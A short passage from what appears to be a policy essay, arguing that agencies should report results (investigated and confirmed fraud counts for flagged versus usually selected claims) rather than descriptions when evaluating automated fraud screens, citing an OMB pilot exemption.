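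A better way to lighten the rules would be to require agencies to report fewer descriptions and more results. For a fraud screen, an agency could publish how many flagged claims staff investigated, how many of those were fraudulent, and the same two figures for claims that staff picked in the usual way. About 400 flagged claims would be enough, and staff would have to investigate those anyway. OMB's exemption for pilots already lets agencies collect such figures quickly, provided they list the pilot, keep it small and end it if the results are bad.
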